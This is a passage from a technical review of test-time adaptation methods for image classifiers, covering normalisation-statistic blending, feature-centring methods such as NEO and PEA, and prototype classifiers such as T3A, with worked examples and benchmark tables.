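| Blend of You and colleagues | 13.8 | 14.5 | 15.5 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 45.6 |
| TTN, with learned weights | 11.7 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 41.1 | 57.7 |

Test-batch statistics still worked better than the source statistics with batches of 16 images, but worse with batches of four. With a single image, they did no better than guessing. Both simple blends of the two helped at every batch size.

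Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021), in *SITA*, add altered copies of the image to the blend. Their method, AugBN, handles each image as follows:

1. It makes a few copies with changed colours, rotations and flips.
2. It passes the image and its copies through the network together. At each batch-normalisation layer it computes a mean and variance in which the original has half the weight and the copies share the other half.
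3. It blends these with the source statistics, which have a weight of 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet.
4. It outputs a prediction and returns to the source model.

AugBN with two copies per image raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 61.4% to 71.8%. Schneider and colleagues' blend, which uses no copies, reached 65.1%. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted model scored 20.5%, Schneider and colleagues' blend 24.5% and AugBN 25.0%, so almost all of the gain there came from the source statistics. The copies can average out effects of position and colour, but they all show the same object, so they cannot supply the missing classes.

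Normalising with statistics from a single test image, without any source statistics, cut accuracy on ImageNet-C to 0.3%. It did much less harm in segmentation, probably because one street scene contains many classes, whereas an ImageNet photograph is labelled with one. When a model trained on scenes from GTA5 was tested on real streets, its average overlap with the true regions was 37.6% with source statistics and 36.7% with single-image statistics. AugBN raised the overlap to 42.8%.

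The best source weight depends on the image, since a clean image needs no correction. Khurana and colleagues also tried eight weights for each image, kept the three whose predictions had the lowest entropy, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose to 73.1% on CIFAR-10 and 25.5% on ImageNet-C. Like TENT, this method assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct. It needs no backward pass, but the network must process each image with all eight weights.

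If the conditions are steady, a system can also learn from earlier images. Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, start from the source statistics and update them with each new image. Their method, DUA, computes the running mean after image $k$ as

$$\hat\mu_k=(1-r_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+r_k\,\mu_k,\qquad r_k=0.1\times0.94^{\,k}+0.005,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean over the image and its altered copies. The variance follows the same rule. The early steps are large, so the statistics move quickly towards the new conditions, and the later steps are small, so single images do not disturb them. From these settings, the source statistics still have a weight of 63% after five images, 25% after 25 and 12% after 100. The constant 0.005 keeps the updates from stopping altogether.

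DUA reduced the error of a 26-layer network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 49.2% to 36.4% after five images, 28.3% after 25 and 27.2% after 100. On ImageNet-C, it reduced the error of a ResNet-18 from 86.2% to 78.2%, close to the 77.3% that Mirza and colleagues obtained by recomputing the statistics on the whole test set. In simulated fog, DUA raised an object detector's average precision for cars from 30.9% to 51.4%. When the conditions alternated between fog and clear weather, the detector lost some accuracy after each return to clear images but recovered quickly.

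DUA uses no gradients, but its main experiments made 64 altered versions of every image, though eight worked almost as well. Mirza and colleagues conclude from 300 random shuffles of the test data that sample order does not matter. But random shuffles rarely produce long runs of one class, so this experiment does not cover streams ordered by class.

### Learned weights for each channel

TTN, the last method in the table of error rates, learns how much each channel should rely on the test batch. For a channel with weight $\alpha$, where the test mean differs from the source mean by $d=\mu_t-\mu_s$, it computes

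$$\tilde\mu=\mu_s+\alpha d,$$

$$\tilde\sigma^2=(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2+\alpha\,\sigma_t^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)\,d^2.$$

The last term, which the simple blends leave out, accounts for the distance between the two means. With a test weight of 0.8 and the means of 0 and 3 from the earlier example, it raises the blended variance from 3.4 to 4.84.

Lim and colleagues choose the weights before deployment, using labelled source images and altered versions of them. They compute the gradients of the classification loss with respect to each channel's scale and shift, once with the original images and once with the altered ones. If the two gradients point in different directions, the channel is sensitive to the change, and its weight starts high. Further training on altered images then adjusts all the weights, with a penalty for moving far from their starting values. The rest of the network stays fixed,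 and no backward pass is needed after deployment.

With batches of 200, TTN had a slightly lower error than TENT on CIFAR-10 (11.7% against 12.1%) and about the same error on CIFAR-100. With single images on CIFAR-100, TTN did worse than no adaptation, while both simple blends still helped. This is probably because TTN's weights stay the same at every batch size. Schneider and colleagues' formula gives the source statistics more weight as the batch shrinks.

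### Skewed classes and ordered streams

Larger batches do not solve the problem if consecutive images show the same things. Gong and colleagues reordered corrupted CIFAR-10 images so that those of the same class tended to arrive together, and processed them in batches of 64. Recomputing the statistics on each batch gave an error of 73.4%, compared with 42.3% for the unadapted model. The same method gave an error of 21.6% when the images were in random order. On ImageNet-C sorted by class, its error was 96.9%, compared with 86.1% without adaptation.

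Naturally ordered data produced the same failure. For objects cropped from consecutive frames of driving video with simulated rain, recomputing the statistics raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%. It also raised the error on two sets of recordings from wearable sensors and smartphones, in which people continue one activity for a while. Using a running average of the batch statistics reduced the error on the ordered CIFAR-10 stream only from 73.4% to 63.6%, still far worse than no adaptation. LAME, the output correction that later sections describe, did better than the unadapted model on this stream because it uses the order.

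Gong and colleagues' own system, NOTE, has two parts. One is instance-aware batch normalisation, which corrects each image separately and only if its statistics differ from the source statistics by more than chance would explain. Let $m$ be a channel's mean over the $L$ positions of one image. If the positions were independent draws from the source distribution, $m$ would have a standard deviation of $\sigma_s/\sqrt{L}$. The layer ignores differences of up to four times this amount and subtracts only the excess:

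$$\mu=\mu_s+\psi(m-\mu_s),\qquad \psi(d)=\operatorname{sign}(d)\,\max(|d|-\tau,\,0),\qquad \tau=\frac{4\sigma_s}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

An analogous rule corrects the variance. After centring, the image's mean is thus never further than $\tau$ from zero.

In the two-class example, the source mean is 1 and the source variance is 1.25, made up of 0.25 within the classes and 1 between them. For an 8 × 8 feature map, $L=64$ and $\tau\approx0.56$. Class A images are now centred at −0.56 and class B images at +0.56, whatever else is in the batch. The classes are closer together than before, but zero still separates them. A severe shift could remove that separation. If fog raised every activation by 3, the image means would lie 2 and 4 above the source mean, and the layer would centre both classes at +0.56.

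NOTE's other part, a small memory, handles such shifts by moving the source statistics themselves towards the test data. The memory holds 64 images and uses the model's predictions to keep the classes balanced. Once it is full, a new image replaces a random one from the most common class. If the new image belongs to that class, it enters only with probability $m_c/n_c$, where $m_c$ is the number of images of the class in memory and $n_c$ the number seen so far. This gives early and late images of a class about the same chance of being in memory. After every 64 test images, NOTE updates its running statistics from the memory and takes one gradient step to reduce prediction entropy.

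NOTE reduced the error on the ordered CIFAR-10 stream from 42.3% to 21.1%, and the error on the rainy driving images from 12.3% to 10.9%. Most of the CIFAR-10 gain came from instance-aware normalisation, which alone, without memory or gradient steps, reduced the error to 24.6% whether the stream was ordered or shuffled. The remaining 3.5 points came from the updated statistics and the gradient steps together, and the experiments do not separate them. However, the network must be trained with the new layers before deployment. For ImageNet, Gong and colleagues trained an existing model for another 30 epochs.

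Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, made the test harder by changing the corruption over time as well. Their system, RoTTA, works with ordinary pre-trained networks. It too normalises with running statistics from a class-balanced memory of 64 images, but it prefers recent and confident examples. When it has to remove an image from a class, it picks the one with the highest value of

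$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a/N}}+\frac{H}{\log C},$$

where $a$ is the image's age, $N$ the size of the memory, $H$ the prediction entropy and $C$ the number of classes. RoTTA then trains the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers by gradient descent. The targets come from a slowly changing copy of the model, and older images count for less.

| Method | Error on CIFAR-10 stream | Error on CIFAR-100 stream |
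|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| Test-batch statistics | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| TENT | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |

NOTE's error on the CIFAR-100 stream rose to about 98% by the end, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to errors building up over a long period of adaptation. They also removed parts of RoTTA one at a time. Its error on CIFAR-10 rose to 47.1% without the memory, to 75.4% when test-batch statistics replaced the running ones, and to 78.2% when plain entropy minimisation replaced the more cautious training. A poor training objective can therefore cause high error even when the statistics are reliable. Every version still used gradients, so it remains unclear how well RoTTA's statistics would work alone.

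A balanced memory depends on pseudo-labels, so a model that assigns most images to one class cannot balance it correctly. A memory of 64 images also cannot hold an example of each of 100 classes. Memory-based statistics can be slow to reflect a sudden change, because RoTTA gives the memory's current statistics a weight of only 5% at each update. The new conditions therefore take about 14 updates to make up half of the running average. *BP-TTA* (2026) similarly argues that batches drawn only from memory lag behind when domains change often. Its method starts from the current batch, removes surplus images of common classes and adds images of rare classes from memory.

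### Batches that mix several domains

A batch can have balanced classes and still give misleading statistics if its images come from different domains, such as fog and clear weather. Suppose that in clear weather the channel from the first example averages 0 for class A and 2 for class B, and that fog raises both values by 6. If half of the images are foggy, the batch mean is 4. After centring, the clear images are at −4 and −2 and the foggy ones at +2 and +4, so the sign indicates the weather instead of the class. Subtracting a separate mean for each condition, 1 for clear and 7 for fog, would put class A back at −1 and class B at +1 in both.

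Schneider and colleagues' gains on ImageNet-C almost vanished when they shuffled all the corruptions together. Khurana and colleagues found the same weakness in methods that adapt continuously with large batches, such as TENT. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81.2% with one corruption type at a time to 67.6% with all 15 mixed. AugBN treats every image separately, so mixing doesn't affect its accuracy of 73.1%, which is lower than the large-batch result with one corruption type at a time but higher with all 15 mixed. *MixNorm* (2021) reports a similar pattern for another small-batch method. It outperformed TENT on mixed corruptions, while TENT could do better with large batches from a single distribution.

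UnMix-TNS is meant to benefit from earlier images without averaging over unlike ones. As *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes it, the method keeps several sets of running statistics and updates each with the samples most similar to it. It then normalises an image with a mixture of the image's own statistics and those sets. In the weather example, one set would ideally settle near a mean of 1 and another near 7.

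Matching images to sets of statistics by similarity works only if similarity reflects the domain more than the class. If two sets settled at means of 0 and 2 in clear weather, they would represent classes A and B. Normalising each image with only the nearest set would then centre both classes at zero and erase the difference between them. Mixing in the other sets reduces this risk but brings back some of the averaging across domains.

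### Practical requirements and small devices

The remedies differ in what they need before and after deployment. The table lists NOTE's normalisation layer separately because the layer works without NOTE's memory and gradient steps.

| Method | Preparation before deployment | Kept between images | Backward pass in use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugBN | None | Nothing | No | Khurana and colleagues |
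| DUA | None | Running statistics | No | Mirza and colleagues |
| TTN | Learn weights on labelled source data | Nothing | No | Lim and colleagues |
| Instance-aware normalisation | Train with the new layers | Nothing | No | Gong and colleagues |
| NOTE, full system | Train with the new layers | Running statistics, 64 images | Yes | Gong and colleagues |
| RoTTA | None | Running statistics, 64 images | Yes | Yuan and colleagues |

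Storing images can use a significant amount of memory on small devices. Sixty-four colour images of 224 × 224 pixels take up 9.6 MB at 8 bits per value, nearly as much as the 11.2 MB that the 8-bit version of LeanTTA used in total. LeanTTA keeps nothing between images, so neither the order of the stream nor a mixture of domains affects its statistics. However, when conditions change gradually, its gain is smaller than the one TENT achieves with large batches.

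FORGE, the method for microcontrollers, instead keeps running statistics. A long run of examples from one class can still skew them, and updating them more slowly helps only if the run ends before the average has moved far.

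## Shifting features in models without batch normalisation

Vision transformers use layer normalisation, so they have no stored means and variances to replace. A distribution shift can still move their features. Several methods measure this movement on the test stream and shift the features back, usually just before the classifier.

### What layer normalisation leaves uncorrected

For each vector $x$ in a transformer's sequence, with $d$ channels, layer normalisation computes

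$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_j=\gamma_j\,\frac{x_j-m}{s}+\beta_j,$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own $d$ values. Layer normalisation therefore cancels a change that raises every channel equally, but not one that affects only a few channels.

With $\gamma_j=1$ and $\beta_j=0$, layer normalisation turns the vector $(-1,0,1)$ into $(-1.22,0,1.22)$. If fog adds 3 to every channel, the result is the same. If fog adds 3 to the first channel only, the vector becomes $(2,0,1)$ and the result is $(1.22,-1.22,0)$, so the first channel changes sign. When this happens in many images, the channel's mean over the test stream shifts, and nothing in the network corrects the shift.

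Shifts in real transformers are concentrated in a few feature dimensions. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the features that transformers compute for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. One of the models was ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters whose features have 768 dimensions. When the corruption was reduced contrast, the dimension that changed most was one of a group of fewer than 20 in 95% of the images.

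### Activation shifting: moving the test mean to the source mean

The most direct correction is to add the difference between the source mean and the test mean to every feature. Niu and colleagues call this activation shifting. It is one part of their system FOA, which also searches for an input prompt. Before deployment, they record the mean source feature $\mu_S$. For each test batch, the method then

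1. computes the features and their mean $\mu_{\text{batch}}$;
2. updates a running test mean, $\mu_T\leftarrow0.1\,\mu_{\text{batch}}+0.9\,\mu_T$;
3. replaces each feature $h$ with $h+\mu_S-\mu_T$ and passes it to the classifier.

After a sudden change in conditions, the new images take about seven batches to make up half of the running mean.

Because the classifier is linear, the shift amounts to a change in its constants. If $W$ contains the class weights and $b$ the constants, then

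$$W(h+\mu_S-\mu_T)+b=Wh+\bigl[b+W(\mu_S-\mu_T)\bigr].$$

The method adds almost no time or memory because every image in the batch gets the same adjustment to its logits. Niu and colleagues processed 50,000 images with a ViT-Base in 120 seconds, compared with 119 without adaptation, and memory use rose from 819 to 821 MB. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5 rose from 55.5% to 59.1%. The same model classified 85.2% of clean images correctly, so the adjustment recovered about an eighth of the lost accuracy. Expected calibration error rose from 10.5 to 12.7 percentage points.

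### NEO: subtracting only the test mean

NEO averages all the test features seen so far, giving each batch equal weight, and subtracts this average, $\mu_T$, to replace $h$ with $h-\mu_T$. It does not need the source mean. A variant for changing conditions uses an exponential moving average instead.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can correct a prediction. Let class A have the weight vector $(1,0)$ and class B $(-1,0)$, with no constant terms. In clear weather, the feature vectors of A lie at $(2,0)$ and those of B at $(-2,0)$, so their mean is the origin. Fog adds $(3,3)$ to every feature vector, which moves A to $(5,3)$ and B to $(1,3)$. If both classes are equally common, the test mean is $(3,3)$.

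| Image of class B | Feature | Logit for A | Logit for B | Prediction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Clear weather | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | B |
| Fog | (1, 3) | 1 | −1 | A |
| Fog, after centring | (−2, 0) | −2 | 2 | B |

Only the first coordinate affects the prediction here, so fog that moved features along the second axis alone would change their direction without changing any prediction.

The example works because the source mean is the origin, which is not true of every network. Murphy and colleagues justify this premise with neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after the training loss has nearly reached zero. The features of each class shrink towards a single point. The class means end up at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another, and the classifier weights line up with them. The argument runs as follows:

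1. The network has reached neural collapse, after training with cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights.
2. The training classes were equally common.
3. Under these conditions, earlier theoretical work shows that the source features average to zero, $\mu_S=0$. The proof treats features as variables that training can set freely.
4. The displacement of the mean, $\mu_T-\mu_S$, therefore equals $\mu_T$, which needs no source data.

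The transformers that Murphy and colleagues tested had collapsed only partly. For ViT-Base, they measured variation within classes at 0.51 (full collapse would give 0) and how closely the classifier follows the nearest class mean at 0.92 (full collapse would give 1). ViT-Base showed the most collapse overall, but over whole datasets it gained less from NEO than the smaller and larger models. The degree of collapse is therefore a poor guide to how much centring will help.

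The assumption that classes are balanced is reasonable for ImageNet, whose training classes are similar in size, but not for the many datasets in which a few classes dominate. The test stream also has to be balanced, as is the case when batch-normalisation statistics are recomputed.

Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, dispute that the source mean is at the origin. They point out that the learned shift $\beta$ in layer normalisation can move the centre of the features anywhere. After a ReLU, no feature value is negative, so the origin is at a corner of the feature space instead of its centre. A ResNet-50's features follow a ReLU, and NEO raised that network's accuracy on ImageNet-C only from 23.7% to 25.7%. TENT, which also recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics, reached 32.1%.

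A direct measurement on ViT-Base supports the premise. Murphy and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each clean feature and the feature of the same image with Gaussian noise. The average was −0.44 without correction. It rose to 0.51 when they subtracted the true displacement $\mu_T-\mu_S$ and to 0.49 when they subtracted $\mu_T$ alone, so leaving out the source mean made little difference. A nonzero source mean does not reduce accuracy if it adds the same amount to every logit.

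Although NEO improved alignment, it raised accuracy only from 57.0% to 57.7% on Gaussian noise, the corruption used for these cosine figures. The unadapted model was already right more than half the time, even though its features pointed away from the clean ones on average. Most of the displacement must therefore have been in directions that hardly affect which class the model chooses, like the second axis in the example.

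### How much centring helps

Murphy and colleagues adapted ViT-Base on 512 images of each corruption and measured accuracy on the same images. Average accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.2%, and accuracy did not fall on any corruption. Activation shifting with the source mean gave about the same gain. Almost half of ViT-Base's average gain here came from reduced contrast, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 58.2%. The next largest gain was on fog, from 65.8% to 71.2%. Only ViT-Base improved this much on reduced contrast; the smaller model rose from 16.0% to 19.7% and the larger one from 39.7% to 42.9%.

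Estimating the mean from a single image improved average accuracy on the remaining data by 1.5 points, and using more than 64 images added little. A mean estimated from one kind of noise or blur also tended to work for similar corruptions. However, NEO adds the current batch to the mean before it predicts, so if the first batch contains only one image, the centred feature is exactly zero and the prediction depends only on the classifier's constants.

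In another experiment, Murphy and colleagues estimated the mean from 50 images of a single class. Accuracy on the other 999 classes rose by more than 3 points. Neural collapse can explain this result. Subtracting the mean of class $c$ removes both the shared displacement and the class's own mean $\mu_c$. Under full collapse, $w_k^{\top}\mu_c$ is the same for every other class $k$, so removing $\mu_c$ does not change the order of those classes. The logit of class $c$ itself falls sharply, but the experiment did not measure accuracy on that class, which is the accuracy that matters when a stream is sorted by class.

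### What one shared shift cannot repair

A shared shift changes the difference between two logits by the same amount for every image, so it cannot give each image a different correction. Suppose a classifier predicts class A when a feature's first coordinate is positive and class B when it is negative, and fog adds $t(1,1)$ to the feature, where $t$ varies with the fog's density. A class A image in light fog, with $t=1$, moves from $(2,0)$ to $(3,1)$. A class B image in dense fog, with $t=6$, moves from $(-2,0)$ to $(4,6)$. Any constant shift that makes the class B image's first coordinate negative also makes the class A image's negative, so at least one prediction will be wrong.

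Murphy and colleagues divide the displacement of an image $x$ from class $c$ into three parts. If $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted image, then

$$h(\tilde{x})=h(x)+\Delta_G+\Delta_c+\delta,$$

where $\Delta_G$ is the movement of the overall mean, $\Delta_c$ the additional movement of the class mean, and $\delta$ whatever is particular to the image. On Gaussian noise, removing $\Delta_G$ raised the cosine similarity to 0.51, and removing $\Delta_c$ as well raised it to 0.64. The rest of the distance to 1 was specific to individual images. Removing $\Delta_c$ also made the lengths of the features less like those of the clean ones, with the average difference rising from 3.65 to 5.47. Length affects how confident a prediction is. In any case, $\Delta_c$ is not available in use, because computing it requires labels and clean images.

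*Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) likewise attributes the loss of accuracy under domain shift to individual features moving away from the classifier weights of their true class. This movement also makes pseudo-labels unreliable, so they are a poor basis for estimating a separate shift for each class.

Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, try to estimate part of the individual displacement without labels. Their method, TALOR, splits each feature into components along directions that the classifier amplifies and components along "tail" directions that have little effect on the logits. Corruption shifts both sets of components. TALOR fits a linear regression on the test stream to predict an image's displacement in the amplified directions from its tail components, then subtracts this prediction and a shared mean. The regression can also remove useful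 information if the tail components vary with the class.

Yang and colleagues tested a vision transformer on streams in which half of the images belonged to classes it had never learned. TALOR raised accuracy on the known classes from 49.8% to 55.9%. The image-specific term alone raised it only to 51.0%, so most of the gain depended on the shared mean. The image-specific term did more to separate known from unknown classes. The score for this separation, where chance is 50%, rose from 68.0% to 80.8% with that term alone and to 83.5% with both.

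### PEA: aligning mean, variance and covariance at every block

Correcting only the final feature also leaves any damage from earlier layers in place. *ZOTTA* (2026) reports that in an unadapted ViT-Base, clean and noisy images form separate clusters at nearly every layer. *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (Ma, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) visualised features at successive blocks of transformers and convolutional networks, and found that corruption moved the features as a group, changed their spread, and altered the correlations between channels, a change the paper describes as rotation.

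Their method, Progressive Embedding Alignment (PEA), corrects the mean, variance and covariance. Before deployment, it records the mean $\mu_{s,l}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_{s,l}$ of the source features at each block $l$. These statistics take up about 30 MB for ViT-Base. Each test batch then goes through the network twice.

The first pass measures how far the batch mean $\mu_{b,l}$ and variances $\sigma_{b,l}^2$ are from the source values, and rescales the distances to weights between 0 and 1:

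$$d_l=\lVert\mu_{s,l}-\mu_{b,l}\rVert_2+\lVert\sigma_{s,l}^2-\sigma_{b,l}^2\rVert_2,\qquad w_l=\frac{d_l-\min_k d_k}{\max_k d_k-\min_k d_k}.$$

The second pass transforms the features $F_l$ at each block and blends the result with the original:

$$Y_l=(F_l-\mu_{t,l})\,\Sigma_{t,l}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{s,l}^{1/2}+\mu_{s,l},\qquad F'_l=(1-w_l)F_l+w_lY_l.$$

Here $\mu_{t,l}$ and $\Sigma_{t,l}$ are running test statistics, in which each new batch has a weight of 2%. Multiplying by $\Sigma_{t,l}^{-1/2}$ removes the correlations of the test data and gives every direction unit variance. Multiplying by $\Sigma_{s,l}^{1/2}$ then restores the spread and correlations of the source data. With a single channel, the transformation reduces to $(x-\mu_t)\,\sigma_s/\sigma_t+\mu_s$, which is the same correction as recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics. If the average prediction entropy suddenly rises well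 above its running average, which suggests that conditions have changed, PEA restarts the statistics from the current batch.

On ImageNet-C, with the corruptions in sequence and no reset between them, PEA raised the accuracy of ViT-Base from 55.5% to 64.5%. Accuracy reached 66.5% when PEA also averaged the predictions over each image and two altered copies. A ResNet-50 improved from 27.8% to 42.7%, or to 44.8% with the altered copies. The second pass increased the time per batch of 64 images from 0.18 to 0.31 seconds on a server.

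PEA's improvement over NEO's shared shift depended on the corruption. On Gaussian noise, ViT-Base reached 57.7% with both methods. On elastic distortion, which bends the image, it reached 69.9% with PEA and 49.8% with NEO. The two experiments used different protocols, but a gap this large suggests that shifting the mean alone left most of the correctable damage in place.

More thorough alignment can also do more harm. Ma and colleagues added the parts of PEA one at a time, starting with full alignment at every block.

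| Version of PEA, ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 with corruptions | ImageNet-C |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adaptation | 61.6% | 55.5% |
| Full alignment at every block | 67.0% | 25.2% |
| With weights for each block | 68.3% | 52.9% |
| With weights and running statistics | 75.7% | 64.5% |
| With altered copies as well | 77.0% | 66.5% |

On ImageNet-C, alignment therefore helped only when the statistics covered more than one batch. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to 25.2% to single batches giving unreliable estimates. A covariance matrix for 768 channels has almost 300,000 distinct entries, and a batch of 64 images can include at most 64 of the 1,000 classes. With running statistics, however, PEA reached 61.6% on ImageNet-C even when images arrived one at a time. It also raised the accuracy of ViT-Base from 61.6% to 72.0% for CIFAR-100 images with all 15 corruptions shuffled together.

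PEA rescales the weights, so the block with the largest distance always gets full alignment, however small that distance is. PEA also assumes that features with the right mean and covariance are in the right place, which need not be true. If a shift swapped the positions of classes A and B in the two-dimensional example, the mean and covariance would stay the same and PEA would leave every prediction wrong.

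### TACT: removing directions that augmentation reveals

Trimming, unlike a shared shift, makes a different correction for each image. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, assume that irrelevant properties of an input, such as the colour of the stain on a tissue slide, correspond to particular directions in feature space. Their method, TACT, finds these directions by changing the irrelevant property deliberately. For each test image, it

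1. makes many altered copies that keep the object or tissue the same but vary, for example, the stain colour;
2. computes the features of the image and its copies;
3. uses principal component analysis to find the $m$ perpendicular directions $e_1,\dots,e_m$ along which these features vary most;
4. removes those directions from the original feature,

$$\hat{h}=h-\sum_{i=1}^{m}(h^{\top}e_i)\,e_i;$$

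5. removes them from every class's weight vector too, averages the trimmed weights over all test images so far, and classifies $\hat{h}$ with the averages.

In the example with uneven fog, the features vary along $(1,1)$. Removing that direction turns the class A feature $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$ and the class B feature $(4,6)$ into $(-1,1)$. The first coordinates now have the right signs, and the density of the fog no longer affects them. But if fog moved the features along $(1,0)$, the direction that separates the classes, trimming would set both first coordinates to zero and remove the information the classifier needs.

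Liu and colleagues express this condition using a two-class score that is positive when the prediction is correct. The score is the sum of a contribution from the removed directions and one from the rest. If these are −3 and +1, the total is −2 and the prediction is wrong, but trimming removes the −3 and corrects it. If they are +3 and −1, trimming turns a correct prediction into an error.

Trimming the weights as well as the feature makes a difference only because TACT averages the weights over images with different directions. It would have no effect for one image and its own directions, where $\hat{h}^{\top}\hat{w}_c=\hat{h}^{\top}w_c$ because $\hat{h}$ has no component in the directions removed from $\hat{w}_c$. On recordings of birdsong, trimming the feature alone raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 22.7% to 25.9%, and the full method raised it to 31.1%. On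 slides of possible tumours, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 69.4% with feature trimming alone and to 70.2% with the full method.

TACT depends on knowing which changes are irrelevant. For example, general-purpose image augmentations often alter colour, even though colour helps to identify a strawberry. Liu and colleagues found that a small number of copies often failed to reveal the right directions, while 128 or more were enough. TACT needs no backward pass, but with 128 copies it needs 129 forward passes per image. The researchers used test labels to choose how many copies to make and how many directions to remove, so the reported gains may be too optimistic.

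## Replacing classifier weights with class prototypes

Instead of moving test features back towards the source features, a method can leave them in place and move the vectors that the classifier compares them with. A linear classifier prefers class A to class B when

$$(w_A-w_B)^{\top}h+b_A-b_B>0,$$

so its decisions depend on one vector and one constant per class. Replacing them changes the decisions without touching the rest of the network.

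Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021), in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization*, first measured how much a better classifier could improve accuracy. On VLCS, the set of four photograph collections, fine-tuning only the classifier raised accuracy in an unseen collection from 72.5% to 82.9%, compared with 84.7% for fine-tuning the whole network. The features therefore already contained most of the useful information, but finding a better classifier without labels is harder.

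### The T3A algorithm

Iwasawa and Matsuo's method, T3A, builds a prototype for each class from a "support set" of features. The set $S_c$ for class $c$ starts with a single member, the class's own weight vector scaled to length 1, $w_c/\lVert w_c\rVert$. For each test batch, T3A

1. computes the features and gives each image a pseudo-label with the original classifier;
2. scales each feature to length 1 and adds it to the support set of its pseudo-label;
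3. keeps the $M$ members of each set with the lowest prediction entropy under the original classifier;
4. averages them into a prototype, $\mu_c=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s\in S_c}s$;
5. assigns each image to the class with the largest $\mu_c^{\top}h$.

An image can thus influence its own prediction. The pseudo-labels always come from the original classifier, so a distorted prototype cannot produce further wrong pseudo-labels. The network runs only once per image, and the extra computation is roughly one more pass through the last layer.

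### An example with three images

Let $w_A=(4,0)$ and $w_B=(0,4)$, with no constants, and let $M=2$. Each support set starts with one vector of entropy 0.09. Three images arrive one at a time, each with a feature vector of length 1.

| Image | True class | Feature | Original logits for A and B | Pseudo-label | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | A | (0.8, 0.6) | 3.2, 2.4 | A | 0.62 |
| 2 | B | (−0.6, 0.8) | −2.4, 3.2 | B | 0.02 |
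| 3 | A | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4, 3.2 | B | 0.62 |

The first image joins A's support set and moves A's prototype from $(1,0)$ to $(0.9,0.3)$. The second moves B's prototype from $(0,1)$ to $(-0.3,0.9)$. The original classifier wrongly assigns the third image to B, so T3A adds it to B's support set. That set then has three members, and T3A drops the third image because it has the highest entropy. The third image scores $0.6\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=0.78$ for A and 0.54 for B, so T3A classifies it correctly.

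Suppose instead that the first image belongs to class B and has the feature $(0.96,-0.28)$. The original classifier assigns it to A with 99% probability, so A's prototype moves to $(0.98,-0.14)$, away from the real class A images. The third image now scores 0.48 for A and 0.54 for B, so T3A gets it wrong. Without the first image, the third would have scored 0.60 for A, and T3A would have classified it correctly.

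T3A's entropy filter cannot repair this error because it removes mistakes only when the model is uncertain about them. The mislabelled image has an entropy of 0.04, so a later, correctly labelled image with the feature $(0.8,0.6)$ and an entropy of 0.62 cannot displace it.

### The original experiments

Iwasawa and Matsuo trained a ResNet-50 on all but one domain of a dataset and tested it on the remaining domain, repeating this for every domain and with three random seeds. They used VLCS, PACS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. They chose $M$ using held-out images from the training domains, so the choice did not depend on test labels.

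| Dataset | No adaptation | T3A |
|---|---:|---:|
| VLCS | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| PACS | 83.6% | 85.3% |
| Office-Home | 66.4% | 68.3% |
| TerraIncognita | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Average | 68.6% | 70.1% |

Adjusting the same classifier by gradient descent to reduce entropy lowered the average to 67.6%. Across ten architectures, T3A raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points. It was less reliable on TerraIncognita, where it reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation from 45.8% to 44.6%. For that network, T3A averaged 68.5% over the four datasets, compared with 68.0% for TENT and 67.8% without adaptation. TENT did about as well as T3A when Iwasawa and Matsuo used labelled test-domain images to choose the settings.

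Later comparisons gave mixed results. In *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022), T3A was the only existing method tested that improved accuracy on every dataset. *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance* (2022) added T3A to a model trained to keep the angles of its features stable across domains. Average accuracy stayed at 86.6% on PACS and 78.9% on VLCS, probably because the prototypes had little to correct in that model.

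### AdaNPC: voting among stored samples

A prototype reduces a class to one average. Iwasawa and Matsuo suggested keeping all the reliable samples instead, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaNPC*, developed a method that does so. Its memory starts with the features and true labels of the source images. For each test image, AdaNPC

1. finds the $k$ stored features with the highest cosine similarity to the new one;
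2. adds up the similarities for each class and predicts the class with the largest total;
3. stores the new feature with its predicted label if the prediction is confident enough.

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on the excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier. Suppose that $k_s$ of the neighbours come from $n_s$ source samples and $k_t$ from $n_t$ stored test samples, with $k=k_s+k_t$. For two classes, equal votes and covariate shift, the bound is, up to constants and with high probability,

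$$\Bigl(k^{-1/4}+\frac{k_s r_s+k_t r_t}{k}\Bigr)^{1+\beta},\qquad r_s=\Bigl(\frac{k_s}{c_s n_s}\Bigr)^{1/d},\quad r_t=\Bigl(\frac{k_t}{c_t n_t}\Bigr)^{1/d}.$$

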